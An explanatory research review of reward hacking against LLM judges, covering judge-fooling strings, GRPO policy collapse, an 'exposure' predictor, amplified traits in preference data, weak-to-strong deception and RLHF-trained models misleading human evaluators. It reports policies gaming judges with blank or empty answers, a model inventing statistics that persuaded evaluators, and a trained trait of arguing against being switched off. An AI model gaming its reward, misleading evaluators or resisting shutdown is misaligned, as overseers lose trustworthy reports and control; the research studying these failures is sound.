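*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the policy's responses with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only the kind of opening that announces a solution, yet the judge kept rewarding them.

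The team then submitted ten such strings as complete answers to questions from five datasets. Some were opening phrases in various languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. None answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any one string on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
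|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that other teams trained specifically to check answers, and Master-RM is the researchers' own defence.

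All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are not reliably safe. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two Qwen models released in 2026 on 14 strings of this kind. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single symbol as the right answer to 84.7% of maths problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string on at most 1.5% of them.

Larger judges were not consistently better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models combined good agreement with fairly low false-positive rates, but those rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

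Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five attempts. This lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school maths, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. These results suggest that a judge can repeat the same mistake across several attempts, although developers sometimes treat agreement among repeated verdicts as a sign of confidence.

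Hiding the question from the judge, so that it saw only the response and the reference answer, worked better. This cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted wrong answers on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question works out the answer itself and then credits the response with it. The method helped much less on open-ended questions (62.3% to 50.1%), and responses to some of those can't be judged without seeing the question.

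The researchers trained Master-RM, a 7-billion-parameter judge, on 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM, plus 20,000 new examples labelled as wrong. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a solution by GPT-4o-mini, and none of these sentences matched the ten test strings. Master-RM agreed with people about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers.

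Most of the improvement came from the original training data, though. Both judges started from Qwen2.5-7B, whose average rate was 12.6%, and that data alone reduced it to 1.1%. The extra 20,000 examples mainly reduced the remaining errors, such as those on strings that Multi-sub RM accepted about a tenth of the time on general reasoning questions.

### Three tests of the same strings

*AdvJudge-Zero*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2026, replaces the hand-picked list with an automatic search. Li and colleagues wanted strings that a policy might write during training, so they looked for ones to which a language model assigns high probability, unlike the gibberish that many automated attacks produce. They report three tests, which measure different things.

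In the first, the string was the whole answer. The researchers tried six general-purpose judges on four datasets, and the false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. This rate counts every question on which at least one string in the collection fooled the judge, and the collections were large. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH dataset, 936 strings together fooled the judge on 99.85% of questions. The best single string fooled it on 32.7% and the best ten together on 61.5%, whereas the ten hand-picked strings from *One Token* fooled it on 68.0%. The automatic search therefore found many more strings that worked, but they weren't necessarily stronger than the hand-picked ones.

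In the second test, each string followed a wrong answer, usually a short sentence answering a different question. Without the string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these answers. The table compares the results of the two tests, averaged over the four datasets.

| Judge | String as the whole answer | String added to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
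| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 5.8% | 0% |

The second column also counts a success if any of several hundred strings worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Most judges evidently notice a stated wrong answer even when a misleading string follows it. They are much easier to fool when the response gives no answer to compare with the reference.

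Judges accept wrong answers for different reasons. The errors of Omni-Judge, a specialized maths judge, came mostly from strings that imitate the hidden formatting of a chat. When the researchers removed those from one set of strings, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%. One ordinary conversational word was enough to make Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A developer could strip odd formatting from responses before judging, but can't delete ordinary words.

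The third test gave the policy no strings and trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the others in its group. The policy was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the judge was Qwen3-30B. Each run produced 8,000 answers to MATH problems, and the researchers called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

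Five of ten runs collapsed. In one of them, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, then shortened them rapidly, and by step 170 it was submitting blank answers. Across these runs and ten more on grade-school maths, 88% of the accepted wrong answers were blank. The policies also wrote a few hundred strings that resembled the chat formatting the search had found.

### Training a judge to reject them

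Li and colleagues fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples to harden it against the strings. Half were correct answers in untidy wording, labelled "yes". The rest were bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings inside a plausible sentence, all labelled "no". They then tested the judges on strings found with models from other families, which the judges had not seen in training. Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

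The same recipe did not help Omni-Judge, whose rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. A couple of types dominated its training strings. When the researchers sorted the same strings into nine types and sampled each type equally often, the rate fell to 10.0%.

A repeat of the search found 3,954 new strings. The hardened Qwen3-30B judge accepted at least one of these on 10.3% of questions, far more than the 0.4% in the first test but still a large improvement on the original judge. A search that used the hardened judge's own predictions found no working strings in 807 attempts.

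With the hardened Qwen3-30B as the reward, none of ten runs on MATH collapsed, compared with five of ten for the original judge, and the median number of accepted wrong answers fell from 168 to 40. On grade-school maths, collapses fell from three in ten runs to none, and the median fell from 86 to 17. The difference in collapses on MATH is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.03, Fisher's exact test). With so few runs, the difference on grade-school maths could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.21), but the median fell there too, so the defence probably helped. Even with the hardened judge, the average answer in two of the ten MATH runs shrank to fewer than 30 words by the end.

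A larger policy exploited the original judge less. In three runs, a 7-billion-parameter policy gave between 96 and 191 wrong answers that the judge accepted, and each run stayed below the threshold for a collapse.

Two other judges gave the most surprising results. When the strings were the whole answer, General-Verifier had accepted them on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. But when it supplied the reward, training collapsed in all five runs, and about half of all outputs were wrong answers that it had accepted. If a solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it. Omni-Judge had accepted at least one string on 86% of questions, yet training against it did not collapse even without the defence, because the small policy never wrote the strings that fool it. A list of strings that fool a judge is evidently a poor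 guide to what happens in training unless we also know what the policy tends to write.

### Which mistake a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. Some patterns fool a judge easily but almost never appear in the policy's answers, and others appear often but rarely succeed. What matters at the start is how many rewards a pattern earns. They call this its exposure:

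exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate for it

The expected number of rewarded responses with a given pattern in each training step is the number of responses in the step, multiplied by the fraction that contain the pattern and the rate at which the judge accepts it. Each step in the experiments had 256 responses. In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, which gives 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern earlier, although the judge accepted the second more often.

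To test the idea, the researchers controlled how often each pattern appeared. They fine-tuned a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with worthless answers that followed 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The researchers recorded every exposure before training, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. A hidden checker compared the answers with the true solutions. A pattern counted as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

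The study had 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, three versions of the policy, and hard or easy problems. Nine used three other judges on hard problems, and three were controls whose policy had seen no worthless answers. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is frequency multiplied by false-positive rate. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs it had neither.

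These 12 runs started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The researchers therefore did six more runs, each from its own starting policy with only two patterns added, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and a single factor predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

The false-positive rate alone predicts whether a policy will exploit a pattern nearly as well as exposure does. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the false-positive rate scored 0.937 and exposure scored 0.974. The false-positive rate's main weakness is in predicting which of several flaws the policy will find first.

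Exposure also predicts when the exploitation starts. If a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to pick up a pattern, doubling the exposure should halve the time it takes. In the main runs, exploitation started after about 140 training steps at an exposure of 2 and just under 70 at an exposure of 4. No policy in those runs began exploiting a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

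A judge's accuracy on normal responses did not predict how well it resisted exploitation. One of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier, is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that another team had fine-tuned to check answers. On the policy's normal responses, its balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

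The two results don't contradict each other. The accuracy test used the policy's usual answers, which almost never take these forms, so a judge could fail on every one of them and lose hardly any accuracy. Reinforcement learning changes what the usual answers are. (A similar thing happened in CW-PO when Afzali and colleagues had the small annotator label the policy's new responses during training.)

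Blocking one flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. The researchers repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate didn't change which pattern the policy exploited, because it had been exploiting a different one. When they blocked the pattern it had exploited, the policy found another within 10 or 20 extra steps.

Exposure measured before training is a poor predictor of what happens later. In six runs, a second pattern became common after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. By then the policy was writing the first pattern so often that most answers in a group earned a reward, so only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could do better than average. A rare pattern that the judge accepts very often can therefore take over late in training if the policy still writes it occasionally.

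The experiments used small models, and the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Without these added examples, this policy wrote any of the 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. Zhao's and Li's teams saw collapses without adding such examples, so adding them is not required. It is still unknown how often larger policies write worthless answers by themselves, and whether those answers would belong to the 14 known types.

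### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. This is partly because of how GRPO turns rewards into updates. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it.

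Suppose the group has eight answers and the judge accepts a fraction q of them. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above average. The sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing one by the other gives

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers in a group, q is 1/8 and the accepted answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and each accepted answer's advantage is 0.54. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement on a hard prompt, where every honest attempt fails, as on an easy prompt.

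In the experiments, the vulnerable judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The corresponding advantages are about 2.6 times as large on hard problems (1.7 to 2.0) as on easy ones (0.7 to 0.8).

How often the judge accepts a pattern matters as well as the size of the advantage, because a rejected answer has a negative advantage. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 61% is a clear improvement on hard problems, where about 21% of all answers pass. On easy problems, where about 64% pass, the policy does slightly better by solving them. This fits the results, in which some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the level needed on hard problems, and still did not spread.

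It also explains the one blocked-pattern run in which exposure predicted the wrong pattern. The predicted pattern's false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the judge's 26% acceptance rate for all answers, so the policy had little to gain from using that pattern.

The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between the two sets. Still, in 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, exploitation occurred on the hard set alone in seven pairs and on the easy set alone in none. This is a problem for developers because the prompts that the policy can't yet solve are often the ones where training could teach it the most, but they are also where a judge's mistakes have the greatest effect.

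### Similar failures outside mathematics

A rising reward can hide a growing share of wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a judge accepts an answer from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and notes that training maximizes only the first. Suppose that at the start of training a judge accepts 40% of answers, and 5% of those it accepts are wrong. By the end it accepts 90%, and 60% of those are wrong. The reward has more than doubled, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct has fallen from 38% to 36%.

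*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a milder version in medicine and science, using a judge that checks each response against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while scores from a stronger panel of judges improved much less and levelled off. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two rose together. That judge was wrong about between 15% and 28% of the criteria it newly credited during training, but this share did not grow, so the policy was apparently not learning to exploit the errors.

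*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents in simulated environments, describes an agent that learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated content until the judge could no longer assess it properly and approved it. Adding a separate check on the style of the output stopped this. The fix worked because somebody had read the outputs and noticed the pattern.

### From accepted answers to confident ones

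Nearly all of this evidence measures how often judges accept wrong answers. But confidence weighting depends on the judge's confidence, and a judge can accept many wrong answers with low confidence in each. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), for example, most attacks that changed a safety judge's verdict also lowered its confidence.

Two results in *AdvJudge-Zero* come closer to measuring confidence. The first is that strings that shifted the judge's gap between "yes" and "no" further also fooled it on more new questions, with a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that the most successful strings push the judge further than needed to change its answer, though it doesn't show how much further.

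The second study used a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers took 100 responses that a benchmark marks as the worse of two and inserted strings found with a much smaller model. The average rating rose from 2.68 to 4.16, and the share rated 4 or higher rose from 38% to 81%. These figures come from the best string of each length, so a typical string would raise ratings less. Together with the ratings from Raina and colleagues, they show that meaningless text can change a graded score substantially. Neither study used those scores to weight training.

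We can therefore only infer how a policy would respond to graded confidence. The natural extension of exposure would multiply it by the average weight of the accepted answers. For example, a judge might accept one pattern 60% of the time with an average weight of 0.1, and another 20% of the time with an average weight of 0.9. If the policy writes both equally often, the second earns three times as much total weight even though the first is accepted three times as often. An audit that counted only acceptances would wrongly rank the first pattern higher.

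Graded rewards might also make a judge's flaws easier to find. With yes-or-no rewards, a policy learns nothing from worthless answers until the judge accepts one. If the reward were the probability of "yes", an answer that raised it from 0.10 to 0.14 would get a higher reward than the others in its group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the difference in scale. If seven answers get 0.10 and one gets 0.14, the advantage of the last is 2.47, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected the rest under yes-or-no rewards. The policy could therefore move towards a flaw in small steps while the judge still rejected every answer.

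Hard prompts would probably matter for weighted preference pairs too, but for a different reason. Suppose a developer scores each response by the judge's gap in favour of "yes" and uses the difference between two responses' scores as the margin. A worthless answer with a gap of 3 would beat an honest failed attempt with a gap of −3 by 6, and the pair would receive a weight of 0.995. The worthless answer would lose to a correct solution with a gap of 4, but correct solutions are much rarer on hard prompts than on easy ones.

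In its standard form, CW-PO labels a fixed set of responses once, so the policy cannot adapt to the annotator. These pressures would arise if a developer kept labelling the policy's new responses during training (a model that writes the stored preference data can influence it in other ways). Testing for them would take little extra work, because Li and colleagues already compute the gap for every string. A developer could record the gap for each wrong answer that the judge accepts and check whether the gaps widen as the policy learns.

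## Models that influence the preference data they are trained on

Developers often generate even a fixed set of responses with the policy they are about to train. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, the annotator ranks them, and developers train the policy on the rankings. The updated policy may then write the responses for the next round. The annotator can only choose among the policy's responses, so if every good response praises a certain brand, even a perfect annotator will keep choosing praise for that brand.

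A model doesn't have to intend this influence, because a habit spreads even if it only happens to appear in the responses that win. Updating the annotator as the policy changes may not help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

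### A habit that comes with better answers

The most detailed test of this loop is the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on responses from GPT-4.1-mini so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", the model would write good answers that mention "AI" and poor answers that don't. About a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts contain those words. The good answers were accurate and safe, while the poor ones told the user to do something harmful and gave no warning. After this training, the model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its responses to prompts containing "can you" and 11.8% of its responses to other prompts.

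The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 41.21% of pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%. When 20 people instead picked the best and worst responses for about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

Training on these pairs, with either PPO or DPO, raised the share of responses that mention "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00. Most test prompts would not have contained the trigger, so the behavior must have spread well beyond it. GPT-4.1's quality ratings also rose as the keyword became more common, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought training was going well.

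The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other traits, using best-of-N sampling instead of further training. This method generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The traits included promoting Tesla or Nike, claiming that one gender is superior, and arguing against being switched off. All nine became more common as N grew.

Raising N from 1 to 16 increased the share of answers that mention "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%, even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better than the others. The share didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

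### Reward models that dislike the keyword

Scoring the responses with a reward model that was not trained on the tampered data may not fix the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four such models, and best-of-N sampling with them still made the keyword more common. This happened even though, when two responses had similar content, all four models scored the one without the keyword higher in 70% to 87% of cases.

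The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, help explain this. In the matched pairs, the keyword lowered the average score by about 4.5 points. But among the responses the tampered model wrote, those with the keyword averaged −6.3 and those without it averaged −37.4, a difference in quality of about 31 points, which is too large for the 4.5-point penalty to offset.

The tampered pairs can also affect a model that never had the habit. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on those pairs, then used the reward models to train two ordinary models with PPO. The share of responses that mention "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are far smaller than the rise to 1.00, so the largest effect seems to need both the biased data and a policy that already links the keyword to quality.

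Relatively few biased pairs were enough to corrupt a reward model. The researchers mixed pairs in which only the chosen response contained the keyword into ordinary HH-RLHF data, at 0%, 3% and 5% of the total. At 5%, best-of-N sampling began to amplify the keyword, about as strongly as with the original tampered dataset.

In all of these experiments, the researchers started with a model they had trained to link the keyword to quality. They say it remains an open question whether such a link would arise in standard training. Their main experiment also used an extreme difference in quality, since the poor answers were actively harmful, but the test with slightly better answers suggests that the effect doesn't depend on such a large difference.

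### What confidence weights would probably add

Even without weights, pairing the best of four responses with the worst produces larger differences in quality than pairing responses at random. If quality is normally distributed, the best and worst of four differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average, while two random responses differ by 1.13. The pairing also produces more pairs in which only one response shows the trait. In the experiment, 41% of pairs had "AI" in exactly one response, compared with about 26% that would be expected from random pairing at the tampered model's keyword rates.

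Confidence weights would probably concentrate it further, because judges were unusually sure about these pairs. Overall, GPT-4.1's rankings agreed only moderately with Gemini 3 Pro's (Kendall's tau of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But when GPT-4.1 ranked a response with the keyword first and one without it last, Gemini 3 Pro agreed 99.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 99.4%. A developer who measured confidence by agreement between judges would give these pairs almost full weight.

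The weight-share formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the pairs with the keyword have a weight of 0.964, and the ordinary HH-RLHF pairs have a mean weight between 0.245 and 0.38, as in the earlier examples. If keyword pairs made up 5% of the data, they would hold 12% to 17% of the total weight. They would need to make up only 1.3% to 2% of the data to hold 5% of the weight. If the weight share determines when the trait starts to spread, weighting would bring the threshold below 3%. This is an inference from arithmetic, which could be tested directly by training a reward model on the 3% mixture with and without weights.

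### Attempts to detect and prevent the effect

Hahm and colleagues built a detector that works even if the developer doesn't know what the trait is. It samples 512 responses to a prompt, splits them by reward, and checks whether the high-scoring and low-scoring responses form separate clusters in a language model's internal representations. The detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for a normal one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which would give a developer a clue to the trigger.

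The detector is much less reliable for individual prompts. Only 44% of the prompts it flagged contained the trigger, and it missed 44% of the prompts that did. One likely reason is that a reward model also separates good answers from bad ones when neither has the trait.

The researchers also tested four ways to prevent the effect, one of which was to repeat the whole loop. In each new round, the best model so far answered 2,560 new prompts and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the old and new pairs, and trained the initial policy again with it. The keyword spread about as quickly in rounds two and three as in round one, more slowly in round four, and much less in round five.

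This happened because the best models mentioned "AI" in almost every answer. Both responses in a new pair usually had the keyword, so the label didn't show whether the keyword was preferred. Pairs in which only the chosen response had the keyword fell from 41.21% of the data to 16.88%. But response quality also improved more slowly in round five.

The other three methods change the reward model:

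- InfoRM tries to discard information that has no bearing on the preference.
- RRM adds pairs in which the rejected response is a good answer to a different prompt, so that superficial features are less useful for predicting the label.
- WARM averages the parameters of several reward models.

With WARM, the share of responses that mention "AI" still reached 1.00, and the policy's win rate against the original model was above 0.9. InfoRM kept the share to at most 0.59 and RRM to at most 0.67, but their win rates reached only 0.64 and 0.70, respectively. In best-of-N sampling, all three methods amplified the keyword to nearly the same degree. None of the four methods removed the trait while keeping the full gain in quality.

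### When the policy knows more than its annotator

CW-PO's annotator is usually much smaller than the policy, so the policy may know things the annotator doesn't. It could then behave badly in exactly the cases where the annotator can't tell. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception.

The experiments used a harmlessness dataset split into three parts of 4,000 pairs each. A weak model trained on the correct labels for the first part and then labelled the second part. A strong model trained on those labels, and the third part was used for testing. The main models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B.

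The researchers then repeated the strong model's training with a competing goal. In one version, they directly rewarded some harmful predictions. In the more realistic version, they added pairs about helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. A new mistake is a test pair that the strong model gets right without the competing goal and wrong with it.

To decide what each model knows, they trained separate copies on correct labels. A model knows the answer to a pair if its copy gives the right response at least 75% confidence. The deception score is then

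deception score = new mistakes on pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't / all new mistakes

Yang and colleagues count any score above zero as deception, so their definition doesn't involve intent. In the reward-model tests, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the weak model. Scores generally rose with the difference in ability between the two models. The pattern was similar with DPO and a related method.

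One test prompt asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. When trained on correct labels, GPT-2 gave the safe response a probability of 43% and Mistral-7B gave it 99%. After training on GPT-2's labels, Mistral-7B gave the safe response only 53%. Adding the helpfulness pairs reduced this to 30%, which counts as deception under the definition.

A simpler explanation for this example is that GPT-2's labels had already brought Mistral-7B close to 50%, so a small push was enough to reverse its answer. More generally, a strong model that learns from a weak one will probably be least certain where the weak labels are least reliable, and a competing goal will reverse those answers first.

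Yang and colleagues found that the deception score grew faster than the share of pairs that only the strong model knows, and they argue that stronger models are therefore themselves more prone to deceive. The comparison does show that the rise in the score isn't simply due to an increase in the number of such pairs, but uncertainty could still explain it.

When they compared training on weak labels with training on correct ones, they found similar mistakes even without a competing goal. They acknowledge that this result is ambiguous because the strong model may simply have learned the weak model's errors.

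### Why confident labels did not solve the problem

Yang and colleagues also tested whether better labels would reduce deception. They kept only the pairs for which the weak model assigned at least 75% confidence to the correct response, which a developer couldn't normally do because it requires the correct labels. The deception scores still didn't fall consistently.

The researchers suggest that the strong model might infer what the weak model knows from the topics of the remaining pairs. But the same result could occur without any inference about the weak model. The filter removes the harmlessness pairs that the weak model finds difficult, so the strong model gets no direct guidance on similar cases, while the helpfulness data still influences its answers.

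Another test weighted each pair's loss by |2p − 1|, where p is the weak model's confidence in the correct response. This equals the CW-PO weight, because the model's own label has probability p or 1 − p. The weighting had only a limited effect on the deception score. The test used reward models and soft labels, which pass the weak model's confidence to the strong model, so it did not test CW-PO itself. But the result suggests that giving confident labels more weight does little for cases where the annotator is unsure.

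Having the weak model train a model of intermediate ability, which then trained Mistral-7B, lowered the deception scores but didn't eliminate the problem. All these results come from single training runs.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct replication. The closest follow-up is *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026). Its main measure, blind-spot deception, counts mistakes that the strong model makes confidently when the weak model is uncertain. This is stricter than the original score in one respect, because the original also counts hesitant mistakes. The electricity example would count only if 70% confidence in the harmful response were above the chosen threshold.

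### Wrong answers that people find more convincing

People can also be the weaker party in this arrangement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers harder for people to recognize (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, with rewards that imitate human approval. In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs. For the reading task, the researchers compared a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments with one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that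 people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
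|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The evaluators also put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

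After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests, which the model hadn't seen during training.

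Wen and colleagues did not instruct the model to mislead people. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained model misled people far less often and its answers improved. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the problem. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on the model trained with the imperfect reward.

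Unlike most studies of judge errors, this one also recorded evaluators' confidence, as a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% probability that an answer was correct. After the model was trained, evaluators accepted more wrong answers to reading questions with 100% confidence, and more wrong programs, mainly with 75% confidence. The CW-PO formula would convert 100% and 75% confidence to weights of 1 and 0.5.

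These weights are only an illustration. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the evaluators' choices as true probabilities. The evaluators also judged single answers, not pairs, and the researchers didn't use these judgements for another round of training. If a developer trained on such judgements, some of the wrong labels would probably have high weights, and the policy would learn from them. The effect could be smaller if evaluators had more time or better tools for checking answers, but the study didn't test this.

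### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

A model influences its preference data most directly when it labels the data itself. Some methods reward a model for giving high probabilities to the tokens it writes. Others have it answer a question several times and reward the answers that match the majority. Both are based on the assumption that an answer is more likely to be right when the model is more confident in it.

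Some evidence supports that assumption. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) scored solutions to maths problems by the average probability a model gave to the tokens of the final answer. On RewardMATH, which asks for the one correct solution among ten, Qwen2.5-7B scored 27.1% with this method and about 13% when it graded solutions in the usual way.

The researchers then had the model write several solutions to each problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and kept the pairs with the largest differences in confidence. Two rounds of DPO on these pairs raised the RewardMATH score to 38.7%. Known answers determined which solution was correct, so confidence affected which pairs were selected but couldn't reverse a label. This makes the method much safer than letting the model label its own answers.

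He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens without known answers. In their main example, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is therefore

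p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and various others 25%. With β = 1, one full optimization raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the right one to 21%. A second takes them to 83% and 10%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula contains no term for correctness, so the method improves accuracy if the most common answer is right and reduces it otherwise.

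He and colleagues saw both effects. When they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, the majority reward at first worked at least as well as known answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five kinds of reward and many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

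The way a run failed depended on how the researchers measured certainty. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging a measure of uncertainty over the tokens avoids this, but a model can lower the average by repeating predictable text.

He et al. also trained the model on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding certainty. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made its most likely answer more likely. Even so, training on problems where the top-scoring response was usually wrong sometimes corrected the model's answers to other problems. They conclude that rewarding certainty can be useful on small datasets, where training changes the model less.

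### Collapse in programming

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same early gains and later decline in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either test cases or one of four measures of certainty as the reward. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the best certainty reward produced 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps, while test cases produced 15.4% after 100 steps. By step 100, accuracy with the certainty rewards had levelled off or fallen. With one of them, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, accuracy was down to 9.3% by step 200.

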